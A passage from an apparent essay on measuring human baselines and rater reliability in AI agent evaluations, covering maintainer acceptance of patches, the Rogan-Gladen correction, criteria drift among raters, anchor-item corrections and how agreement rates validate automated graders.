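The maintainers rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. METR infers that the maintainers' subjective standards affected whether nearly mergeable patches were accepted.

This explains perhaps half of the rejections. About 40 of the 47 patches scored at least 80%, and the maintainers accepted 32. If all the accepted patches were among those 40, eight of the rejected patches were near misses and seven were not. Since the overall average was 90%, those seven must have averaged roughly 50% to 70%. A maintainer who considers a patch 60% finished probably has objections beyond matters of taste.

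Some of the rejections may reflect disagreement between maintainers, since the person who reviewed a patch for METR was not necessarily the one who had merged it. Standards may also have changed since the merge. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are old, and a project may have since adopted new conventions or discovered that a fix caused trouble.

The review conditions also differed. The maintainers had no author to question and, without the usual automatic checks, could not see whether a patch passed the project's style checker. But some conditions favoured acceptance, because METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests.

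Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed. Scikit-learn had two maintainers, but METR divided the patches between them at random. If both had reviewed the same human patches, their disagreements would have given a rough measure of the first cause. Comparing recently merged patches with older ones would help isolate changes in standards. METR could also have told the maintainers afterwards which of the rejected patches their projects had merged and asked whether they stood by their verdicts, much as the NeurIPS organisers did with split papers.

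The cause matters because METR's adjustment treats all the rejections as noise. If the maintainers rejected good human patches through ordinary disagreement or because a tool was missing, they presumably rejected good agent patches for the same reasons, and the agents' acceptance rates should be adjusted upward to compensate. But if five of the 15 rejected patches fall short of what the projects now require, the maintainers accepted 32 of 42 good patches, or 76%, and the agent's raw rate of 34% should be adjusted to 45% instead of 50%.

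### When dividing by the baseline is right

Dividing by the human baseline is a special case of a correction from epidemiology, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Here it is used to estimate how much work is acceptable from the judgments of a rater who makes mistakes.

Let p be the share of an agent's deliverables that are acceptable. The raters accept a share s of the acceptable ones (their sensitivity) and a share f of the unacceptable ones (one minus their specificity). The observed acceptance rate r combines the correct and the wrongful acceptances:

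r = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

If raters never accept bad work, f is zero and the formula becomes r/s. METR's method goes one step further and uses the human baseline as s. The result is the share of acceptable agent work only if

1. all the human patches were acceptable,
2. raters accept good agent work as often as good human work, and
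3. raters never accept bad work.

The third condition is the least plausible, and relaxing it makes a noticeable difference. Suppose raters accept 10% of bad work, like the rater in the example of the 100 deliverables, and that s is 68%. An observed rate of 34% then becomes (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%, where division gives 50%. The difference is largest for weak agents:

| Observed acceptance rate | Divided by 68% | Rogan-Gladen, with 10% of bad work accepted |
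|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 29% | 17% |
| 34% | 50% | 41% |
| 50% | 74% | 69% |
| 68% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that produced nothing acceptable would still have 10% of its work accepted, and division would raise that figure to 15%. Division also understates improvement. If an agent's observed acceptance rate rises from 20% to 50%, the full correction gives a fourfold increase in its share of acceptable work, while division gives a 2.5-fold increase.

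For METR's data the effect is smaller, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so maintainers could wrongly accept only patches that passed. They accepted about 40% of those. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, about 51% of the passing patches were acceptable, which is 29% of all the agents' patches, compared with 33% by division. METR's average gap between tests and maintainers would then be about 28 percentage points instead of 24, so allowing for wrongful acceptances strengthens its main conclusion.

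The 10% figure is only an illustration, since METR did not measure f. The closest measurement is the check on patches that had failed the tests, where the maintainers found a valid patch for one problem in 27. METR counts that patch as a mistake by the tests, but it could equally be a mistake by the maintainer. Even if it was the maintainer's mistake, one in 27 is compatible with any rate up to about 19%. Bad patches that pass the tests are also probably harder to spot than ones that fail. To estimate f properly, evaluators could slip in patches with confirmed serious faults and count how many the raters accept.

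The second condition could fail in either direction. In the threshold model of the NeurIPS scores, reviewers accept a paper just above the threshold little more than half the time, and one far above it almost always. A human patch that has been through several rounds of review may be well above a project's threshold, while an agent's acceptable patch may only just clear it. If the maintainers accepted 68% of good human patches but only 55% of good agent patches, an observed acceptance rate of 34% for the agent would mean that 62% of its patches were acceptable, rather than the 50% obtained by dividing 34% by 68%.

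If only the first condition fails, dividing the agent's acceptance rate by the human rate still gives a fair comparison between the two. Suppose raters never accept bad work and are equally sensitive to good work from both sources, but a tenth of the human patches are unacceptable. Sensitivity cancels in the division, so the adjusted score of 50% means that the agent's work is acceptable half as often as the human work. The agent's actual share of acceptable work would be 45%, half of the human sample's 90%.

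#### How precisely 47 patches fix the baseline

With 32 acceptances out of 47, the 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted score for a raw rate of 34% could therefore be from 43% to 63%, even if the 34% were exact. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty, as METR acknowledges in its description of the statistics. The baseline interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the verdicts were independent, although they come from only four people.

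METR's average gap would be 15 points with a baseline of 54% and 29 points with a baseline of 80%. The gap would disappear only if the baseline were as low as 40%, the rate at which the maintainers accepted agent patches that had passed the tests. That is well below the 54% to 80% interval, so the finding that the tests overstate mergeability holds, though the size of the overstatement is uncertain. To save time, METR had the maintainers review only half of the human patches. At the same acceptance rate, reviewing all 95 would have narrowed the interval to roughly 58% to 77%. This would have made all five models' scores more precise, because they share the same baseline.

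### Human work as the pass mark

The Remote Labor Index uses human work differently. The professional's deliverable is the pass mark, and nobody judges whether it would pass.

The human baseline is below 100%, because a second professional who did the same projects would not pass them all. If the second professional were exactly as good as the first and evaluators always had a preference, they would prefer the second one's work half the time, for a baseline of 50%. Ties count as passes, so if evaluators considered the two equally good on half of the projects, the baseline would be 75%. The instruction to judge as a reasonable client probably produces many ties, so the true figure may be higher still. The best agent's 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 results is far below either baseline, at about a third of 50% and a fifth of 75%. The missing baseline will matter more when an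 agent reaches 50% or 60%, because nobody will know whether it has caught up with professionals.

The reference work may also be better than average. Brand and Burnham report that the freelancers who supplied it had each worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They sold old work samples for an average of $41 each, and presumably did not choose their worst.

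Measuring the human baseline would be fairly cheap. The original clients paid an average of about $600 per project, so commissioning a second human deliverable for each of 40 projects would cost around $24,000 at that price. The usual evaluators could judge these alongside the agents' work. Forty verdicts would give a margin of error of about 13 points, small enough to distinguish a 50% baseline from a 90% one.

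According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, Upwork tested agents on 322 real jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction, and expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each. Scoring the original deliverables against those criteria would show how often accepted human work passes, and would require no new human work. If many of them failed, the criteria would be stricter than the paying clients were.

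#### Head-to-head comparison

GDPval needs no separate baseline because graders choose between the human's work and the agent's. An agent exactly as good as the professionals should win as often as it loses, however severe the graders are, because each grader applies the same standard to both deliverables.

The score that would show a model to be equal to professionals still depends on how one counts ties. Brand and Burnham give the leading result in February 2026 as 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time and score 57% with ties counted as successes, so 57% is the figure to compare with 74%. Another version of the same model scored 71%, with 21% ties, which makes the equal score about 60%. By this measure, both versions were ahead of the professionals.

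The comparison doesn't measure whether either deliverable was good enough to use. It also compares the agent with only one professional's version of each task. Brand and Burnham add that some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's version, so the highest possible win rate is unclear. Asking graders for a separate acceptance verdict on each deliverable before they compare the two would supply the missing information. This would add little to their work because they already study both deliverables.

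#### An employer's standard

Epoch AI judged agents by the standard it sets for its own staff. In its October 2026 test, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would receive, and one attempt with no human help. A rubric score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the work.

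Human drafts are often sent back for revision too. Hong and colleagues show a clean chart that an Epoch designer made for one of the tasks next to a cluttered one by Fable 5.1, but they give no rubric score for the designer's chart. They also don't report how often Epoch accepts its employees' first drafts, which makes an acceptance rate of zero hard to interpret. If Epoch accepted half of them, an agent of equal ability would almost certainly have had at least one of 11 tasks accepted. If it accepted only one in five, such an agent would have had none accepted about 9% of the time. The employee acceptance rate would also help interpret the November test, in which Hong again found that no model met the employee standard.

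The zero also depends partly on which tasks were in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Leaving out such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what agents can't do yet, but it means the result is not an estimate of how much of Epoch's work an agent could do.

Epoch's judges are well placed to assess the work because they would use it themselves and know what good versions look like. The faults they describe, such as presenting a failure in an experiment's setup as a finding, would be serious in anyone's work. Epoch's staff seem unlikely to make such mistakes often, so the agents were probably below the human level. Scoring even a few employees' first drafts on a rubric would help show how far below.

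### Choosing which human work to compare

All of these references are selected for success in some way. METR uses human patches that projects merged, and the Remote Labor Index uses finished commissions. Another Epoch evaluation, InnovationEval, has an even more selective reference (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asks agents to discover a new machine-learning technique and compares the gain in performance with that of a published human invention. The best agents achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. But the human technique comes from a successful paper, and most research ideas don't lead to one. A typical researcher given the same task and budget might also achieve only a fraction of the gain, so the 15% compares agents with a good published result rather than measuring them against a researcher's ability.

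Estimating the raters' sensitivity requires known-good work, so selection does no harm when the baseline is used for that purpose. A random sample of all human pull requests would give too low a figure, since some of them deserve rejection. METR says that it is not comparing AI with humans under equal conditions.

#### Unequal chances to revise

METR's agents had a single attempt, whereas a merged human patch has usually been reviewed and revised. The gap between the maintainers' acceptance rates, 68% for human patches and 40% for agent patches, therefore reflects both differences in ability and the agents' lack of a chance to revise.

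One remedy is to judge human first drafts as well. Software projects usually keep the earlier versions of a pull request, so METR could have submitted the original human attempts along with the merged ones. The acceptance rate for the originals would probably have been well below 68%. The sample would also have to include attempts that projects never merged, because contributors whose patches were eventually merged were probably better than average.

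Alternatively, agents could get the same help, with a maintainer commenting on each rejected patch and the agent trying again. This is closer to how people work, but each extra round takes more of the maintainer's time, and the maintainer then has to judge a patch they helped shape. METR suggests that future work instead compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision.

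Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index and GDPval both give the agent a single fixed set of instructions, whereas people often go back and forth with a client. In the July 2026 results for the Remote Labor Index, the agents could revise after criticism from another AI agent, but that critic had only the brief to go by. A human freelancer could have asked the client what the brief left out. But the agents had up to 24 hours per project, 30 professional applications and, where a task needed it, a powerful graphics processor. Some of these differences favor humans and others favor agents, so no single adjustment would make the conditions equal.

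### Hiding who made the work

Knowing who made something can change how people judge it. Reviewers for the WSDM conference favoured famous authors when they could see the names. Raters might similarly be harsher on work they believe an AI made, or more forgiving if they expect less of AI.

METR hid the source of the patches but admits that the maintainers could sometimes have guessed it. A maintainer might remember a human patch from the project's history, and AI-written code has typical mistakes and stylistic patterns. The maintainers knew that some patches came from humans, but not that the projects had merged them. If they recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% baseline is too high and the agents' adjusted scores are too low.

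Evaluators can test whether they successfully hid the source of each patch by asking raters to guess it after each verdict. The share of correct guesses is a poor measure, as is a raw agreement rate, because it can be high when raters give the same answer every time. METR's main comparison had 265 agent patches and 47 human ones, so a maintainer who always guessed "AI" would have been right 85% of the time. It is better to compare the share of human patches that raters label as human with the share of agent patches that they label as human. If the shares are equal, the raters could not tell the sources apart. If they differ, evaluators can check whether acceptance depends on the guess, but a link would not by itself show bias, since raters may guess "AI" because they found a fault.

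Evaluators cannot always remove clues to a deliverable's source without changing the work. GDPval's graders did not know which deliverable came from an AI, but long dashes and other habits could reveal the source. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that AI lost mostly because it formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly, and less because of errors. Formatting is therefore both a clue to the source and a legitimate reason to prefer the human's work. Putting every deliverable into the same format would hide the source better but also correct one of the agents' main faults. It seems better to remove only clues that a client would not care about, such as a model's references to itself.

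The Remote Labor Index has a harder problem, because its evaluators need to know which deliverable is the professional's to use it as the standard. Adding work by second professionals to the attempts being evaluated would help here too, since evaluators would no longer know whether the attempt they were judging came from an agent.

Hiding whether a human or an agent wrote a pull request is better for judging how good the work is. Verdicts given with the source visible are a better guide to what projects would do with agents' work, because maintainers usually know when an agent has written a pull request. They may also have good reasons to check it differently, for example because no human author will be around to maintain it.

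### Proposed standards for human baselines

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues argued that human baselines in AI evaluations are often neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. They drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and used it to review 115 published baselines. Their recommendations include giving people and models the same tasks and accounting for how much effort the people put in. METR's human patches fit the first recommendation well because they solve the same problems as the agents' patches. Effort is harder to account for, since people wrote those patches years earlier for other reasons.

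*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, makes similar recommendations. Developers who use a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgments or earlier models' scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the standard and found that the developers provided many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few.

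Both sets of recommendations are mainly about people taking a test with an answer key. With acceptance judgments, the baseline depends as much on who judges the work as on who made it. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, is fairly open about its freelancers' experience, but readers can't infer from that how often its evaluators would accept another freelancer's work. Measuring that rate requires having the evaluators judge such work.

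## How raters' standards change while they judge

Raters' standards can change over time or as they see more work, which is called criteria drift. A human baseline from one round of judging is a fair comparison for a later round only if the raters keep the same standards. METR's maintainers, for instance, may have rejected some merged patches because their projects had become stricter since the merge. Standards can also change within a single study, over a few weeks or even a few dozen deliverables.

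Four different things can look like drift, and they call for different evidence:

| What happens | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater discovers a criterion by looking at the work | After seeing a few faked renders, a rater starts opening every 3D file | Verdicts change on work with one particular feature, and the rater's written reasons begin to mention it |
| A rater is inconsistent | A rater accepts a borderline report on Monday and rejects it on Thursday | Repeated verdicts on the same work change in both directions about equally often |
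| A rater's severity shifts | A rater becomes stricter about faults of every sort | Repeated verdicts change mostly in one direction, whatever the fault |
| A field or workplace expects something different | A software project starts to require fuller documentation | Newcomers who have not judged any work in the study show the same change |

To check whether raters are inconsistent or have become stricter or more lenient, evaluators need *anchor items*, unchanged pieces of work that raters judge again at intervals. Suppose a rater judges 100 anchor items in spring and again in autumn, and 20 of the verdicts change. If ten change from accept to reject and ten change the other way, the rater is inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 18 change from accept to reject and only two change the other way, the acceptance rate falls by 16 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to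 chance. In both cases the rater agrees with 80% of their own earlier verdicts, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether their standard changed.

### Criteria that raters discover by looking

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and they watched nine experienced practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, organisations or other named entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad but didn't have to grade all 100. Some stopped after ten, and others continued for up to ten minutes.

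Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first marked an output as bad if even one entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Some outputs they had already rejected could have passed under the new rule.

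Another participant had not considered whether the model should be allowed to take "Nike" from "#Nike" until seeing outputs that handled hashtags differently. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. One of the five also admitted to marking two outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so a consistency test would not have detected that this person had changed their mind.

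Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would stop changing if people had more time, because participants adapted their criteria to whatever the model produced. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors, then regrade earlier work. But the study's sessions were too short to test whether criteria eventually stop changing. Raters presumably find fewer new types of fault as they see more work from one model, then more again when they start judging a different model.

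This was a small qualitative study of a simple task. The volunteers had answered a post about validating automatic evaluators, so they were probably more interested in criteria than most raters. All of them received suggested criteria from GPT-4, and some of their revisions may have been corrections to GPT-4's list. The researchers recorded how many people changed their criteria, but not how many verdicts would have changed as a result, so the study doesn't show how much acceptance rates might shift.

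Professional raters have an advantage over these participants because an experienced maintainer has already seen most of the ways human patches go wrong. But agents fail in less familiar ways. For example, the list of common AI failures that Remote Labor Index evaluators studied would have been hard to write without first looking at agents' work.

### The same rater a few weeks later

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how consistently experts repeat their own ratings. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round, every participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one control idea from a recent paper in their field. The control idea was the same in both rounds, so it served as an anchor item. Participants didn't know that an idea would come back, and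 all the ideas had the same format. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and scored it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

*Test-retest reliability* is how closely a rater's judgments of the same work on different occasions agree. Zhang and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every rater repeats their score exactly and around 0 if the second score is unrelated to the first. The correlation for overall quality was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.76.

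They also calculated how far one person's score would have to move before it counted as a real change. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points. A difference between two ratings contains two such errors, which multiplies the typical error by √2, and covering 95% of chance differences multiplies it by a further 1.96:

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 = 4.39 points

A rater who gave an idea a 5 one month and a 9 the next might not have changed their standards.

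The threshold model from the NeurIPS experiments gives an idea of what this reliability would mean for acceptance judgments, which turn a score into a yes or no. If participants had accepted only control ideas above a fixed score, and a quarter of their ratings had cleared it, about 53% of first-round acceptances would have been repeated in the second round. That is close to the share of papers accepted by one NeurIPS committee that the other also accepted. By this estimate, a second verdict from the same person may be little more predictable than one from somebody else.

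The correlation of 0.59 is only a rough guide to other kinds of work. Participants rated control ideas from their own fields, so a habitually generous person would have given a high score both times, which raises the correlation without showing any ability to tell good ideas from bad. But all the control ideas came from published papers that others had cited, and this narrow range of quality probably lowered the correlation. Participants also rated short summaries of ideas. A finished deliverable gives raters more to check, and their verdicts on factual faults should be steadier.

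Despite its title, the paper gives much less evidence that participants' standards drifted in one direction than that their judgments were inconsistent. The control ideas' average score rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). Removing outliers in different ways gave rises between 0.31 and 0.48, only some of which were significant. Participants did not detectably change how much each quality counted towards their overall score, which they might have done if they had discovered new criteria. A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and their scores rose by 0.13 (interval −0.24 to 0.51). That is compatible with no drift, but also with the 0.44 rise in the control ideas' scores.

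### Correcting for drift with anchor items

Zhang and colleagues had an AI system generate 100 candidate ideas for each participant. In the first round, an automated grader with preset weights picked six of them for the participant to rate. The researchers then fitted the grader to the first-round ratings and had it pick six from the same pool for the second round. The second set scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the unchanged control ideas rose by 0.44 points over the same period. Many studies would have reported the 0.29-point rise as an improvement.

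The correction subtracts the change on the anchor items from the change on the new work:

D = (N₂ − N₁) − (A₂ − A₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the average ratings of the evaluated work in each round, A₁ and A₂ are the average ratings of the anchor items, and D is the corrected change. Here D = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15 (−0.156 before rounding), so the apparent gain disappeared.

This is weak evidence that the tuning failed. The 95% interval for the corrected change is −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. Most of that uncertainty probably comes from the control ideas, since the interval for their change alone is almost as wide (1.13 points, compared with 1.22). The correction used only one anchor item per person, so it added a lot of noise, though it may also have removed a bias.

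#### An example with acceptance rates

Suppose raters judge 200 deliverables from an agent in spring and 200 from its successor in autumn. They accept 60 of the first set (30%) and 84 of the second (42%). The 12-point rise has a standard error of 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 21 points.

The same raters also judge 50 anchor items in both seasons, accepting 25 in spring and 28 in autumn. Their acceptance rate rises 6 points on unchanged work, so the corrected improvement is 12 − 6 = 6 points.

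The rise from 25 to 28 could come about in several ways. Say that nine anchor items went from reject to accept and six went the other way, so that 15 verdicts changed. The standard error of the anchors' change is roughly the square root of the number of changed verdicts divided by the number of anchor items, or √15/50 = 7.7 points. If the errors in the two changes are independent, their squares add:

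standard error of D = √(4.8² + 7.7²) = 9.1 points

The corrected improvement of 6 points therefore has an interval of about −12 to 24. If only three anchor items had changed, all from reject to accept, the estimated drift would be the same but the anchors' standard error would be less than half as large. A rater's inconsistency widens the interval even when it doesn't favor accepting or rejecting overall.

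The corrected estimate therefore has a lower average squared error than the uncorrected one only if the true drift is larger than the standard error of the anchors' change. That standard error is 7.7 points in the example and about 0.28 points in the Duke study. Reducing the Duke figure to 0.1 would have taken about 500 repeated ratings, or eight control ideas per participant, assuming that the ratings varied independently. Zhang and colleagues gave participants only one control idea each because they worried that a longer survey would tire people.

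#### Rejudging the old work

A better option, where raters have time, is to use all of the first round's deliverables as the anchor items. A₁ is then the same number as N₁, and the formula reduces to

D = N₂ − A₂

Both remaining terms come from the second round, so it no longer matters how the raters judged in the first round. In the example, the raters would judge the 200 spring deliverables again in autumn, mixed in with the new ones. If they now accepted 72 of the spring deliverables (36%), the corrected improvement would still be 6 points, but with an interval of about −4 to 16. If the 200 extra verdicts instead went to 100 separate anchor items, each judged twice, the interval would be about −8 to 20.

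Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar design for future studies, in which participants would judge ideas from tuned and untuned versions of the system in the same round. Participants could then compare the two versions without researchers having to estimate drift.

Separate anchor items also have to resemble the first-round work. A small change in severity affects borderline deliverables most, so anchor items that everyone rejects won't show it. In the Duke study, the control ideas scored substantially higher than the AI-generated ones, and participants' standards for strong ideas may not have changed in the same way as their standards for weak ones. Among the control ideas, though, there was no sign that higher-rated ones drifted differently.

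### Stricter verdicts on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena, a public website, offers much more data. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. Voters became stricter about all fourteen pairs that received plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share across those pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

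Chen and colleagues found that individual voters whom they could follow for at least a month became stricter by 1.90 points a month. They identified voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be several people. Later newcomers were also stricter, with their first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived. Newcomers could not have become stricter by voting on the site, so people's general expectations of AI had probably risen, although later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people.

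Voters wrote their own prompts, so harder prompts could have led to worse answers. When Chen and colleagues controlled for language, subject, difficulty and length, the monthly rise fell only slightly, to 1.57 points. But they did not have the text of the prompts, so they could have missed some changes in what people asked. They also can't tell whether voters were demanding better answers or just noticing more faults. A voter who has learned to spot invented references will reject more answers without having raised their standards.

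In 2024, "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. This stability is an advantage of pairwise comparison over an overall verdict, for which raters compare the work with a mental standard that can change.

A change in raters' standards can completely hide models' progress. A typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

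Correcting for drift worked well with this much data. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting that drift reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. The reference pairs added little noise because they had received far more votes than the Duke study's 63 control ideas had.

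Arena's voters are anonymous members of the public with no brief and no professional's version to compare with. The standards of paid evaluators who have both should drift less, though this is a guess. They may also drift in a different direction, since the Duke researchers became slightly more generous, if they changed at all.

### Reviewers of a working agent

*Reliability of AI Agents*, an October 2026 working paper by Zhang and Esposito, studies an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for a recruitment firm. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026, using a checklist with nine categories such as conversation structure, delays and audio quality.

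One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined in May and then scored about half of each batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower. After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's scores rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. The raw average hardly moved over the five months because the second reviewer's lower scores offset this rise. This could happen without either reviewer's standards changing, but the raw average could look the same if a reviewer had grown steadily stricter.

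The adjustment was possible because the two reviewers scored interviews from the same batches. The gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations over nine batches, which is more variation than chance would usually produce. At least one reviewer may have become stricter or more lenient, or some batches may have contained more of the faults that only one of them minded. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the scores would have looked the same as if the agent had improved. Slipping a few interviews from March into every later batch would have provided a check.

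How strict each reviewer was also depended on the question. The second reviewer was much stricter about delays, which the checklist asked them to judge by degree, but the two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen. The reviewer who was stricter on the checklist as a whole flagged critical failures in only 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for the other. A correction based on anchor items with one type of fault may therefore be wrong for work with another type.

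A study can't isolate drift if it changes both the task and the raters' instructions. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that three evaluators relied increasingly on surface cues over three rounds of judging chatbot answers. But the questions and the rating form changed each round, and either could explain the result. Automated graders can also shift, for example after a model update or a prompt change. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell such a shift from a change in the system being evaluated.

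### Fixing the criteria or revising them

Evaluators can prevent one source of drift by fixing the criteria before anyone judges the work. This makes results from different months easier to compare and stops evaluators from adjusting the criteria, even unconsciously, to suit an agent they favour. According to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), several tools for checking automated scoring require users to specify their criteria in advance.

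However, fixed criteria miss failures nobody foresaw. Zhang and Esposito report that reviewers' overall impression of a test version of the interviewing agent fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 over a few weeks, while scores on the nine checklist categories barely moved. One reviewer did almost all the scoring, so differences between reviewers are unlikely to explain the drop. The checklist did not cover whatever had gone wrong, and the firm's scores would have shown almost no sign of it without the question about overall impression.

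Raters who give an overall acceptance judgment can also catch such a failure, but because they are free to count new kinds of faults as they go, they may hold a fault against one deliverable that they didn't hold against an earlier one.

One compromise is to look at a sample of the work, write the criteria, and then freeze them. A participant in the EvalGen study recommended making everyone look at 20 examples first. A sample of that size will usually reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault occurs in 10% of deliverables, a sample of 20 has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of including it. For a fault in 2% of deliverables, the chance is only 33%. The sample should also include work from the agents under evaluation, since newer agents may fail in new ways. Automated graders have the same problem.

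The alternative is to let raters revise the criteria and then regrade the work. At the Remote Labor Index's average of 11.4 minutes per verdict, three evaluators would need about 137 hours in total to regrade one agent's 240 projects, but often they can regrade only some of them. A newly discovered fault is a reason to reject work, so raters need to recheck only the deliverables they have already accepted. For the best agent in the first results, that was about six projects. If raters *relax* a criterion, they need to recheck only the work they rejected for breaking it, though they may have to examine the rest of that work for the first time if they stopped at the first fatal flaw. Partial regrading can correct for changes to specific criteria, but not for a general shift in severity.

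Revising the criteria partway through without regrading earlier work is worse than either approach. Suppose two agents are equally good, and raters would accept 40% of each agent's work under the original criteria and 30% under the revised ones. If the raters finish judging one agent's work before revising the criteria and then judge the other's, the second agent will score 10 percentage points lower. If they judge all the work in random order and revise the criteria halfway through, both agents will score about 35%. That figure doesn't match either set of criteria, but the comparison between the agents is fair.

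Raters could also give two verdicts on each deliverable, one under the original criteria and one under their current standards. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure, because a measure of current satisfaction should reflect real increases in what users need. If software projects begin to require better documentation, an agent that never writes any becomes less useful, and its acceptance rate under current standards should fall. Its rate under the original criteria should stay the same, because its work has not become worse.

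## Human verdicts as the yardstick for automated graders

Regrading old work by hand, or judging every new model as it comes out, takes more expert time than most evaluators have. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour, and each model needed 1,980 of them, which is roughly a working year for one expert. Evaluators therefore want automated graders, usually language models, to replace human raters. They normally approve a grader by checking how often it agrees with people, so human verdicts not only score today's agents but also determine which software will score later ones. If raters regularly make a certain mistake, a grader that makes the same mistake will agree with them more often and appear more accurate.

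### What 66% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with GDPval's experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two experts. Simple algebra shows that 71% is not the ceiling for a grader, so the small gap doesn't mean the grader is almost as good as a grader can be.

Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, one of which is correct. Each expert is right with probability q, and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

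q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q = 0.82. (The other solution, 0.18, would mean that experts are usually wrong.) A perfect grader agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it would agree with a single expert 82% of the time. For a grader that is right with probability g:

qg + (1 − q)(1 − g) = 0.66

This gives g = 0.75. The five-point gap in agreement corresponds to error rates of about 25% for the grader and 18% for an expert, so the grader makes over 40% more mistakes. A grader that agreed with experts 71% of the time would be as accurate as one expert, and it could still improve a lot. A grader that was right 89% of the time would be clearly better than an expert but would agree with experts only 75% of the time.

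The agreement rate also depends on how many experts the grader is compared with. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three experts is right 92% of the time, and the same grader would agree with that majority 71% of the time instead of 66%. GDPval had three experts per deliverable, so an evaluator could have reported either figure.

#### When some comparisons are harder than others

The algebra assumes that experts find every comparison equally hard. At the opposite extreme, they might all give the same answer on 42% of comparisons and in effect toss a coin on the other 58%. They would still agree 71% of the time (42% plus half of 58%). But no grader can predict a coin toss, so even the best one would agree with an expert only 71% of the time, which makes human agreement the ceiling in this case.

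The truth is probably between these extremes, which would put the highest possible agreement rate between 71% and 82%. Evaluators could narrow this range by asking ten experts to judge the same few deliverables. If the experts split about eight to two on most of them, that would suggest a maximum near 82%. A mixture of unanimous verdicts and even splits would suggest one near 71%.

#### Ties

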